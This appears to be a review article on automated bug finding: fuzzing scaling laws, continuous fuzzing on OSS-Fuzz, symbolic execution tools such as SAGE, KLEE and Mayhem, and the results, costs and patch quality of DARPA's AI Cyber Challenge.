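| **Expected flaws found** | **1.7** | **2.7** | **3.7** |

Using ten times as many machines shifts the column down by one row, which adds one flaw. The machines also find the flaws that one machine would have found, in a tenth of the time.

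This depends on the odds being spread over many orders of magnitude. If all five flaws had a chance of one in a billion, one machine would find an average of 0.5 of them in a day and ten machines would find 3.2, so extra machines would be well worth buying. Böhme and Falk acknowledge this, and also that the law fails if only one flaw is left. Their main evidence that the odds for real flaws are spread this widely is that their measured curves resemble the curves they get by simulating such a spread. More directly, they estimated how likely libFuzzer was to find individual vulnerabilities in the Google test suite within 20 seconds. The one in the c-ares library turned up in all 20 runs on a single machine, while those in HarfBuzz and lcms never turned up. The odds clearly differ a great deal, though a test suite of 25 programs is too small to establish the exact shape of the spread. The urn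 model also describes blind fuzzing, where the odds stay fixed, but both tools they tested adjust their seeds as they go.

If the law holds, whoever fuzzes first has the advantage. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google increases its machines from 25,000 to 2.5 million for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. They put the chance that an attacker with twice Google's machines finds one at about 15% or less, which looks too low by their own law. If a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, a doubling should find $5 \times \log 2 / \log 100$, or about 0.75 on average. The attacker's chance of finding at least one would then be roughly even, though few attackers could afford that many machines.

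### Changing the odds

The exponential effort that Böhme and Falk describe has little to do with NP-hardness. NP-hardness concerns every possible method, whereas this effort arises when one particular fuzzer keeps drawing inputs whose odds of triggering the flaw do not improve. Those odds depend on the fuzzer as much as on the flaw. In the four-byte example, splitting the comparison raised them by a factor of $2^{22}$, which for that flaw helped as much as doubling the number of machines 22 times. One practitioner whom Böhme and Falk quote likewise objected that the difficulty of individual bugs is not fixed, and that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude.

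Recent experiments with real processors support both parts of this claim. *DynamiQ* (Yan, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents a fuzzer that gives each processor core its own part of the program to explore. In 24-hour tests on 18 programs, ten cores covered 3.43% more branches than five, and 15 cores covered 6.65% more than five. Coverage grew slightly faster than a strictly logarithmic law would predict (about 5.4% for 15 cores), but tripling the number of cores still added little. Branch coverage is also only an indirect measure of how well a fuzzer finds flaws.

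Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, counted bugs directly. When they doubled a pool of cooperating AFL++ fuzzers (AFL++ is AFL's successor) from four to eight, the mean rate at which the pool triggered bugs rose by only 4%. The pool of eight found 90% of its bugs in the first 2.8 of 12 hours. This may be partly because the test programs contain a fixed set of known bugs, many of them easy to find, so the pool soon had few left that it could find.

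Both groups got much better results by changing the search. Whenever a run triggers a bug, Liu and colleagues copy the fuzzer's whole collection of seeds and continue from there in several independent branches, because they expect bugs to cluster. This found more real bugs per hour of processor time, counting every branch, in 38 of 40 combinations of fuzzer and program, with a median gain of 52%. AFL++ missed one flaw in the database SQLite in all 20 of its ordinary 12-hour runs but found it in all 20 runs with branching. Branching uses extra processor time, but even the 20 ordinary runs combined did not find the flaw.

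Yan and colleagues found nine previously unknown bugs, including a write outside a buffer, in programs that OSS-Fuzz was already fuzzing with the same fuzz targets. They used five cores per program, for at most five days at a time. If the chance that an input triggers a flaw depended only on the flaw, it would be surprising that so much fuzzing by Google had missed these bugs. Some of them may have been introduced recently, however, since the longest runs used the latest version of each program.

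The shape of the curve also varies between methods. In tests on the compiler GCC, *FunFuzz* (2026), which uses a language model to help generate inputs, kept finding new failures for the full 24 hours, while an older method leveled off earlier. *FunFuzz* probably levels off eventually too, at a higher total, as its easy finds run out, but a day is too short to tell.

### Fuzzing code that keeps changing

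Böhme and Falk fuzzed programs that did not change during the experiment, but most software keeps changing, which considerably affects the supply of flaws. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions, typically ten minutes a day, in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects, and the second in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed near a median of 2.19% for more than two thousand sessions.

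Wide variation in how easy flaws are to find would explain the early fall in discoveries, but not the long flat stretch that follows. If the code never changed and total discoveries grew with the logarithm of time, the thousandth session should find only about one seven-hundredth as much as the second. The most likely explanation is that developers keep adding flaws. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found came from recent changes.

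Shirai and colleagues also report that coverage, which grows logarithmically in a single long run, seems to grow linearly under continuous fuzzing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the linear trend appears in the median over all projects, and the mix of projects changes as the number of sessions rises, since only the longest-enrolled projects have thousands of sessions. Within individual projects, the typical correlation between the number of sessions and coverage was practically zero.

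Even with daily fuzzing, new flaws can go unfixed for a long time. Another study that Kato and colleagues cite found a median of 324 days between a bug's introduction and its repair. Developers typically fixed a bug within two days of OSS-Fuzz reporting it, so nearly all of the delay was in finding it. In a simulation with 968 past vulnerabilities, Kato and colleagues added extra fuzzing sessions on days when the code changes looked risky. This took about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 under a simple rule that ignored the risk.

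### When a fuzzer finds nothing

A long fuzzing campaign without a crash limits how likely the next input is to cause one. If a fuzzer has tried a billion independent inputs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the chance of the next input causing one is below about three in a billion. *STADS* (2018), an earlier paper by Böhme, refines this by estimating the chance that the next input will do anything new, such as take a path that no earlier input took. Since an input that triggers a new flaw normally does something new, this estimate is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a new flaw. In one campaign, it had fallen to about two in 100 million after 100 hours.

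These numbers are small, but attackers can try very many inputs. At odds of three in a billion, someone who ran 10 trillion inputs a day, as Google did in 2017, would see 30,000 failures a day. The limit also applies only to inputs that this fuzzer would generate from these seeds and through this fuzz target, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who uses another fuzzer.

The estimates are also unreliable. A coverage-guided fuzzer's inputs are not independent, because each depends on what the earlier ones reached, and Shirai and colleagues cite work showing that the usual estimates greatly underestimate the remaining risk. Spring adds that researchers cannot count flaws the way ecologists count fish, by taking two samples and checking how many appear in both, partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Fuzzing teams decide when to stop by estimating how much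 of the code their fuzzer could ever reach, which no analysis of the program text can determine in general. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking such estimates on artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

The number of bugs found also depends on luck. When Liu and colleagues ran AFL++ on the PDF library Poppler 20 times, for 23 hours each time, the least successful run found one distinct bug and the most successful found 13. A team that had made only the least successful run could have badly underestimated the number of bugs in Poppler.

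Fuzzing has no chance of finding a flaw in code that the fuzz target never calls, however many machines are used. In 2024 Google reported a write outside a buffer in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades (The Hacker News, 2024). Google said the flaw "wouldn't have been discoverable with existing fuzz targets written by humans." It turned up after Google began using language models to write new targets, which extended coverage by over 370,000 lines of code across 272 projects. Google also warned that running a line of code does not show that the line is free of bugs, since it may fail only on particular values. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw, a stray read in old encryption code that went unnoticed for 25 years until someone repaired a broken fuzz target.

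## Finding flaws by solving equations about program paths

A fuzzer that has to guess a whole 32-bit number gets no feedback when a guess is close. Symbolic execution replaces guessing with constraint solving. A tool treats the program's inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions they must meet for the program to reach a particular line, and passes these conditions to a solver, which searches for values that meet them all.

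### A ten-line example

This program reads two whole numbers from a file, each between 0 and $2^{32}-1$, and marks one slot in a table:

```
 1  read key, n
 2  table = 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15
 3  if n > 15:
 4      print "bad file"
 5      stop
 6  if 3*key + 7 == 1000:
 7      n = n + 4
 8  table[n] = 1
 9  print "saved"
10  stop
```

The program checks *n* on line 3 but adds 4 to it on line 7, so the write on line 8 can land outside the table. This happens only if *key* is 331, a value that a random *key* takes about once in 4.3 billion tries.

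A symbolic execution tool calls the two inputs *K* and *N* and follows the program without choosing values for them. At line 3 it splits the analysis in two. On one path *N* is greater than 15 and the program stops. On the other *N* is at most 15 and the program goes on to line 6, where the tool splits the analysis again. On the path through line 7, the variable *n* now holds *N* + 4. Before the write on line 8, the tool adds the condition for a stray write and gives the solver all three:

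$$N \le 15, \qquad 3K + 7 = 1000, \qquad N + 4 > 15.$$

The solver almost instantly returns a witness, for example *K* = 331 and *N* = 12. On the path that skips line 7, a write outside the table would require *N* to be both at most 15 and greater than 15, so the solver finds that no such input exists. If the programmer moved the range check below line 7, the tool could check every path this way and prove that the program never writes outside the table.

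Many tools combine the algebra with ordinary runs, a method known as concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"). The tool runs the program on a valid file, for example with *key* = 5 and *n* = 3, and records the condition at each branch. It then reverses one condition, keeps the ones before it and uses the solver to find a matching input. Here, reversing the condition at line 6 gives *key* = 331. The program takes a new path on this input, and the tool repeats the process with the conditions on that path. If the tool cannot express an operation as an equation, it can use the value from the actual run instead, though it may then miss some paths.

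### Many paths or one hard formula

Each branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths. A loop that checks whether each of 30 characters is a space has $2^{30}$, or about a billion, paths. A tool that checked a thousand paths a second would take 12 days to check them all, and about 37 million years if there were 60 characters. Researchers call this path explosion. If the input can make a loop run any number of times, there are infinitely many paths, and no tool can finish by checking them one at a time.

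The conditions on a single path can also be hard to solve. Deciding whether a set of conditions on 32-bit numbers has a solution is NP-complete. For example, a program might read some bits, compute whether they satisfy a 3-SAT formula, and branch only once, on the result. The program has only two paths, but to find an input for the path where the formula is satisfied, the solver has to solve the formula.

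The programmer could instead test the formula's variables one at a time, with a separate branch for each test. The conditions on each path would then be trivial, but there could be exponentially many paths. Path explosion is therefore related to NP-hardness, since the same difficulty can appear as one hard formula or as many easy ones. Some tools merge paths, which leaves the solver with fewer but larger formulas.

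### How solvers learn from contradictions

These tools use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which simplify the arithmetic and then usually translate what remains into a formula about single bits. They solve that formula by conflict-driven clause learning.

Suppose one condition in a formula requires *r* to be true whenever *p* and *q* are both true, and another requires *r* to be false in the same case. The solver guesses that *p* is true, then guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, then guesses that *q* is true and hits a contradiction. A simple search that only undoes its latest guess might hit the same contradiction for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of the unrelated variables. A learning solver traces the contradiction back to *p* and *q*, adds the condition that they are not both true, and returns directly to its guess about *p*. With *p* true, the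 new condition makes *q* false, so the solver doesn't reach this contradiction again.

This works best when contradictions have small causes, because a condition that mentions only a few variables rules out a large part of the search. Formulas from real hardware and software often have this property, but researchers disagree about what makes them easy. Some credit "backdoors", small sets of variables whose values determine nearly all the others. Others think the variables form clusters with few links between them, which a solver can handle mostly separately. Both explanations fit many industrial formulas, but neither reliably predicts how long a solver will take, and theorists have constructed clearly clustered formulas that are still hard.

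### SAGE at Microsoft

Microsoft began running a concolic tool called SAGE on its own software in 2007, mainly on code that reads files. An early test involved a flaw in the Windows code that reads animated cursor files. Extensive fuzzing had missed the flaw, and Microsoft issued an emergency patch for it in April 2007. According to the article *SAGE* in Communications of the ACM, the tool started from an arbitrary valid cursor file, with no description of the format, and produced a file that triggered the flaw after 7 hours and 36 minutes and 7,706 tests on one processor core. An outside researcher had already reported the flaw, so the test showed what the method could do without discovering anything new.

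SAGE later found about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing of all kinds uncovered during the development of Windows 7, according to Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar's *Billions and Billions of Constraints*. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other tools had missed these bugs. By 2013 SAGE had used more than 500 machine-years of computation.

Solving the formulas, the NP-complete step, took surprisingly little time. In one run, a large Office application executed almost 1.5 billion instructions to read a 47-kilobyte file, and SAGE derived 25,958 formulas from them. The solver settled all of them in 953 seconds, an average of 37 milliseconds each, and none exceeded the five-second limit. It found solutions to 2,980, each of which gave a new test file, and proved that the rest had no solution. Bounimova and colleagues also report on about 304,000 runs with some 300 applications. The average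 time per formula was at most a tenth of a second in 90% of the runs and at most one second in 99%.

These formulas were easy partly because SAGE simplified them first. Before each query, it dropped the conditions that had no unknowns in common with the one it had reversed. This often removed more than 90% of the conditions and cannot cause SAGE to miss a flaw. But SAGE also limited how often it reversed the same branch, and the team later capped the number of formulas per run and the time spent generating them because a few runs took very long. These limits can cause SAGE to miss flaws. The measurements therefore show that a tool can find many flaws while solving mostly easy formulas, but not that every formula about Windows would be easy.

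### KLEE and the standard Unix tools

KLEE, a tool from Stanford, follows many program paths at once. At each branch that could go either way, it copies the program's current state and follows both directions. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler report in *KLEE* that they ran it in 2008 on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix tools for tasks such as listing and sorting files. In about an hour per program, KLEE generated tests that covered 84.5% of the lines of code, compared with 67.7% for the tests the developers had written over 15 years.

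KLEE found 56 serious bugs in 452 programs, including three that had been in Coreutils for more than 15 years. One of those three was in *pr*, which lays out text for printing. Backspaces in the text could make the column position negative. *pr* then calculated too large a width for a tab and wrote past the end of a buffer. A person reading the code could easily miss this. Most of the 56 bugs were memory errors that crashed a program, however, and Cadar and colleagues describe only one as a security vulnerability. It was in the kernel of HiStar, an experimental operating system.

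At first the solver took up 92% of KLEE's running time. The team sped up KLEE by splitting conditions into independent groups and reusing earlier answers. For example, if the solver has shown that *i* < 10 and *i* = 10 contradict each other, KLEE can reject any longer list of conditions that contains both without another query. Together, the two changes cut the average time for the same work from five minutes to 20 seconds, and the number of solver queries from 13,717 to 699.

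The number of paths was harder to control. With a gigabyte of memory, KLEE's peak number of unfinished paths averaged 51,385 per program and reached a maximum of 95,982 for *hostid*, a small utility that prints an identifying number for the computer. In both KLEE and SAGE, solving an NP-complete problem had become a routine step, repeated thousands or millions of times, but the number of paths limited how much of a program they could examine. Worst-case theory does not predict which programs will have too many paths.

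### Mayhem and the Cyber Grand Challenge

Mayhem, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the method from finding flaws to writing exploits. It gave the solver both the conditions for reaching a flaw and conditions describing an attacker taking control of the program, so any solution was a working exploit. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues report exploits for 29 vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs, two of them previously undocumented. When memory ran low, Mayhem saved unfinished paths and resumed them later, which kept it from stalling but did not reduce the number of paths.

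In August 2016 Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch vulnerabilities without human help, attacked one another's programs and defended their own for more than 95 rounds. Mayhem won the $2 million prize despite crashing more than halfway through, Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

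By then Mayhem's developers no longer relied on symbolic execution alone. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, writes that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33%. Those shares understate the solver's contribution, because symbolic execution often produced an input that reached a promising part of the code, and the fuzzer then found the flaw by varying that input. The two methods complement each other, since a solver can get past a 32-bit comparison immediately and a fuzzer can try thousands of variations while the solver works on one path.

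DARPA simplified the task considerably. The programs ran on a special operating system which, according to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), had no threads or shared memory and only seven system calls (requests to the operating system), whereas KLEE's developers had needed to model about 40 for ordinary Unix tools. The contest programs were also new and deliberately contained flaws, so there was always something to find. They were still more than toy examples, according to Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation*. The systems also found and fixed flaws that nobody had planted, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive.

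Mayhem then entered a tournament against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference. It finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, but less than 2% behind the team in 14th place. Brumley recalls a line of code that a human team suspected but could not exploit. Mayhem wrote an exploit for it in a fraction of a second, because it could track a combination of branches too complicated for a person to follow.

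Outside the contest, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs and generated 250 exploits that opened a command shell, at $21 per exploit. Some of these exploits may not represent serious vulnerabilities, because a shell helps an attacker only if it provides access the attacker didn't already have. The study still shows that the method could find exploitable bugs cheaply in ordinary software, where nobody had simplified the operating system or planted flaws.

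### Formulas that remain hard

Solvers cannot practically solve some conditions. Suppose line 6 of the example instead computed SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, on a long secret and compared the 256-bit result with a stored value. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, in no useful pattern. A tool can generate the equations, but the contradictions its solver finds involve nearly all the unknowns, so each learned condition rules out very few possibilities. No published method finds a matching input much faster than trying about $2^{256}$ inputs would.

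A hash protects a line of code from this kind of search only if the attacker cannot change the value that the program compares the hash with. Many file formats include a checksum so that programs can detect damaged files, but whoever writes the file can change that checksum too. They can choose the file's contents first, then compute the matching checksum in the ordinary way and store it, without having to invert the checksum function.

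Solvers also have trouble with some ordinary mathematics. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, tested KLEE on 53 small programs, each hiding a target line behind one kind of obstacle, such as floating-point arithmetic. KLEE reached the target in only 32% to 40% of the programs, depending on which of three solver setups it used. Their tool, Gordian, uses a language model to write helper code for the difficult parts and leaves the rest to the solver. In one mathematical function, for example, reaching the target line required the product of sin *x* and cos *x* to be negative and the absolute value of *x* to be at least 2. The language model wrote a numerical search that works backward from a sine and cosine to a suitable *x*, and the solver handled the other conditions.

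Gordian reached between 45 and 50 of the 53 targets, depending on the language model. The helper code was often wrong, and only 45 of 100 sampled attempts to run a calculation backward led to the intended path. These errors cannot cause false alarms, because Gordian runs every proposed input on the original program. On four real programs that read structured data, Gordian covered 48% to 56% of the lines, compared with at most 26% for KLEE. Across all the tests, the most effective kind of helper code was a short list of plausible shapes for linked data structures. Much of the benefit came from this narrowing, because KLEE has fewer paths to explore when it doesn't have to try every possible arrangement of the links. However, the list can leave out a shape that matters.

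### Choosing paths and modeling the surroundings

Language models can also help decide which paths to explore first. In *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a model marks lines that look vulnerable, and a modified KLEE prioritizes paths that lead to those lines. A good choice can save a lot of time when the tool cannot explore every path.

Real programs also depend on databases, networks and other software for which the solver has no equations. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 11 web applications with 1.16 million lines of Python. On its own, the symbolic execution tool CrossHair could run only 4.5% of the 5,406 functions selected. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a simplified model of each application's database and statements of what each function should do. With these,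 CrossHair could run 81%.

CrossHair explored every path in 3.6% of the functions, usually with a limit of 30 seconds for each property it checked. In another 28.6%, it checked at least 25 paths and found no violation. Granberry and colleagues blame path explosion and operations the solver cannot handle, including hashing, date parsing and some text processing. The database models were also imprecise and caused many false alarms. CrossHair reported a violation in 2,113 functions, but a second agent attributed only 241 of these to real bugs.

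CrossHair found 221 bugs that the agents could reproduce in the real applications. Most were crashes on unusual inputs that the application's checks let through. For instance, the character "²" passes Python's test for digits but causes an error when the program tries to convert it to a number. Many such crashes are nuisances rather than vulnerabilities.

The same language model found far more bugs, 1,824, at a lower cost when it only read the code. But CrossHair found 45 bugs that neither this method nor the agent preparing the code for CrossHair had found. One was in the chat application Zulip, which accepted passwords of any length and passed them to a library that rejects anything over 100 characters. CrossHair generated a 108-character password, and the server returned an error.

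## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, with prizes totaling $29.5 million. The task was much the same as in DARPA's 2016 contest, but the programs were real open-source software in C and Java. Teams again built cyber reasoning systems, which could now use large language models. The organizers hid flaws of their own in the programs so they could count how many the systems missed, which is impossible with ordinary software because nobody knows all its flaws.

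### Rules and scoring

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the contest, based on the organizers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Members of three finalist teams, including the winner, wrote much of the study, though the organizers supplied the data and checked the statistics.

The programs in the final came from OSS-Fuzz, so nearly all of them already had fuzz targets. Experts wrote most of the seeded flaws by hand and modeled them on past flaws, so that no language model could have learned the answers in training. In 16 of the 48 scored challenges, the flaws could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the system received a set of recent code changes and had to find flaws that those changes introduced. The system had 12 hours for a whole program and six for a set of changes, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han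 and colleagues, 2025).

Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models during the final round, which lasted about 143 hours. Teams could not intervene after deploying their systems, so one unhandled failure could stop a system permanently, as *PatchIsland* (2026) points out.

A witness, which the contest called a proof of vulnerability, had to make the program fail when fed through a fuzz target. It earned between one and two points, depending on how early it arrived. A patch earned between three and six points. It had to stop the known witnesses from working, leave the program's normal behavior intact and pass a manual inspection after the contest. In the 2024 semifinal, a system had to find its own witness before it could score for a patch. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against every team's witnesses, so a system could score by repairing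 a flaw it had never triggered. Systems also earned smaller rewards for judging whether a warning from an analysis tool was correct, and up to seven points for correctly linking the witness, patch and warning for the same flaw.

Wrong submissions reduced a system's score on a challenge, but only slightly unless they made up a large share of its submissions. A system with 90% of its submissions correct lost almost none of its score, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of $1-(1-r)^4$, where *r* is the share of correct submissions.

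### Results and costs

The seven systems together found 54 seeded flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They analyzed 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. The counts may differ because DARPA published its count just after the contest ended.

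Official pages also give different totals for the flaws the organizers seeded. DARPA first announced 70 and later corrected this to 63, but the numbers found (54) and patched (43) stayed the same. The correction raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* uses the corrected total, but a DARPA interview about the contest still gives 70, as do Kim and colleagues. DARPA's note on the correction does not identify the seven flaws removed from the count. Its corrected announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68% of the 63 seeded flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

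In the semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, including the Linux kernel and SQLite. Together they found 22 of 59 seeded flaws (37%), patched 15 (25%) and discovered one real bug, in SQLite. Patches took two hours on average. The share of seeded flaws found rose to 86% in the final a year later, which is impressive, especially as only seven systems took part. However, the rise is an imperfect measure of progress because the programs, flaws and budgets all changed, and the move to OSS-Fuzz's standard format saved teams a lot of engineering work on each new program.

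Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, put total spending in the final at about $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and the cost of each successful task at about $152. A successful task could be a witness, a patch, a judgment on a warning or a correct link between them. Dividing the total by the cost per task gives about 2,360 successes, but the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report give only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, which would make the cost about $830 each. DARPA may have included duplicates, since one team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 witnesses for a single flaw. Both per-task figures cover only running costs, not the $2 million that DARPA had awarded each finalist to spend on its system in the year before the final.

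### How three systems divided the work

According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them. All seven ran fuzzers, but they differed considerably in how much of the remaining work they gave to language models.

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. Its designers included any technique that found something the others missed. Several fuzzers ran side by side and exchanged useful inputs. Language models wrote small programs that generated inputs in the right format. They also listed words and values likely to matter to a particular function. Other agents built on language models read the code and marked suspicious places, along with the key lines the program had to execute to reach them.

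One of the fuzzers used these marks to choose which input to mutate next. Half the time it favored inputs in proportion to how well they covered the key lines. A quarter of the time it picked any input that had reached at least one key line, and for the remaining quarter it picked from all inputs at random, because the agents might be wrong. The module built around this fuzzer produced 84 of the 118 witnesses that Kim and colleagues list as having passed the organizers' automatic check.

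*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that symbolic execution contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results, which would be two of those 118 witnesses. Before the final, the team used a language model to describe 13 library functions for which the solver had no equations. They did not let the model write more descriptions during the contest, partly because it often got them wrong.

Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, came second with Buttercup. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used language models only where older tools fell short. The models generated additional test cases for two standard fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java, and program analysis tools supplied information about the structure of the code (Trail of Bits, 2025). Four agents handled patching: one diagnosed the flaw, one chose a strategy, one wrote the patch and one reviewed failed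 attempts. Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup used only models that do not reason at length before answering.

Theori's third-placed RoboDuck relied on language models much more. The models and the static analyzer Infer proposed suspected flaws, and RoboDuck ranked them by the probability that a model assigned to its own verdict. One agent then looked for an input that reached the suspicious line, and another tried to turn it into an input that triggered the flaw. Both could use a debugger. If they had found no triggering input after 45 minutes, RoboDuck could submit a patch anyway, provided its earlier patches had done well enough.

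### What decided the ranking

This table combines scores and spending from Zhang and colleagues with numbers of correct witnesses and patches worked out from their accuracy rates:

| Team | Score | Correct witnesses | Correct patches | Language models | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
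| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $600 | $7,100 |

Teams' scores correlate closely with their spending on language models, but this does not show that the models decided the contest. 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and program analysis, spent only $1,100 on models and found nearly as many flaws as the winner. It finished sixth because a bug in its submission code lost it most of its points for patches.

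Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability. Team Atlanta kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits and Theori largely stopped after the third and fourth, probably because of Wireshark, whose 47 fuzz targets took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, almost a terabyte in total. Lacrosse's coordinating machine ran out of memory early and never recovered. Even Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, silently failed on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents that contained seven of the seeded flaws.

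Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of inaccurate submissions. Only 20 of its 63 patches were correct, and it lost 16.3 points to the penalty for wrong submissions and finished 8.7 points behind. With so many breakdowns and differences in strategy, the final scores are poor evidence about which way of dividing the work between fuzzers and language models is best.

### How hard the seeded flaws were

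Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the contest programs, with 16 processor cores per fuzz target and up to six hours per run. Over three runs, fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 seeded flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java. They also gave two simple patching agents a witness for each flaw. One agent correctly patched 31 flaws and the other 33. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three. However, their fuzzers had an advantage because they ran only on fuzz targets known to reach a seeded flaw, while the contestants had 301 targets to cover.

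The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these finds to language models, because several teams had added little else to their standard fuzzers. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had information about which code had changed, and the changes containing seeded flaws were at most 1,407 lines long. Programs reached some of the other flaws only after decompressing their input or converting it between text encodings. Random changes to a compressed file usually corrupt it, but a language model can write a script that creates the right contents and then compresses them.

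All seven systems missed nine of the seeded flaws, or 16 by the old count. Judging by the figures for the two methods, fuzzing alone found two of these nine. Another two were in curl, a program for transferring data, and required inputs that had gone through several steps of encryption or scrambling. The language models made mistakes that built up over these steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest having tools check the steps, so the obstacle was probably error-prone calculation rather than a cipher that the systems needed to break.

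Fuzzers also did poorly on one target in PDFBox, a library that reads PDF files, where six seeded flaws made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a fuzzer had found an easy way to make the program hang, it kept triggering the same hang and rarely reached deeper code. No system tried temporarily repairing the easy flaw so that the search could continue.

Some systems lost points on flaws that were not hard to find. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only on the second run of an input. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it only once, detected no crash, and discarded an input that would have proved the flaw existed.

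The 86% success rate probably overstates how well such systems would do on natural flaws. The organizers had to put each flaw where a fuzz target could reach it, whereas a natural flaw may be in code that no target calls. Natural flaws in programs from OSS-Fuzz have also often survived years of fuzzing, while the seeded ones were new. Wireshark, systemd and the network tool shadowsocks contained 21 of the 63 seeded flaws, and the organizers made most of these easy to find in order to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The natural flaws that the systems found are better evidence of what they could do, though nobody knows how many the systems missed.

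### Checking witnesses and checking patches

A system earned points for each flaw it demonstrated and lost none for those it missed. It never had to certify that a program was free of flaws, so Rice's theorem was no obstacle. The organizers could check each demonstration by running it.

One small part of the contest did reward negative answers. The organizers sent out 13 warnings about possible flaws, eight correct and five false. Atlantis and Buttercup confirmed a warning only when they had a matching witness, so they could never reject a false one. Buttercup answered only one warning. Atlantis answered eight, but wrongly matched witnesses to two of the false ones. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish accepted that some of their answers would be wrong and had a language model judge the warnings, so they could also reject them. They got ten and nine of the 13 right, respectively.

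Patches are harder to check than witnesses because a good patch must block every way of triggering the flaw and leave everything else unchanged. Automatic checks can only try the known witnesses and the project's own tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's passed all these checks but were wrong when experts read them. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Others stopped an endless loop after an arbitrary number of passes without fixing its cause. The language models cost about $120 for one agent and $222 for the other, but checking each agent's patches took a person a week.

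The finalists did better, although about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were still wrong. In 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, on six recent flaws for *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They found that few patches fully fixed the flaw without changing the program's behavior. They chose complex flaws and sometimes gave the models incorrect information, so the success rate on ordinary flaws may be higher. Attackers have an easier task because they can test an exploit by running it and don't need to write a patch.

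### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, but outsiders found most of them hard to use. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 cloud machines in an environment the organizers had since shut down. Chin and colleagues, many of them from Team Atlanta, adapted its main bug-finding parts to run on a single computer. They tried it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, some of which had been through years of heavy fuzzing. Each search used 16 processor cores for up to 24 hours and at most $50 of language model usage. They found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When they published, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six.

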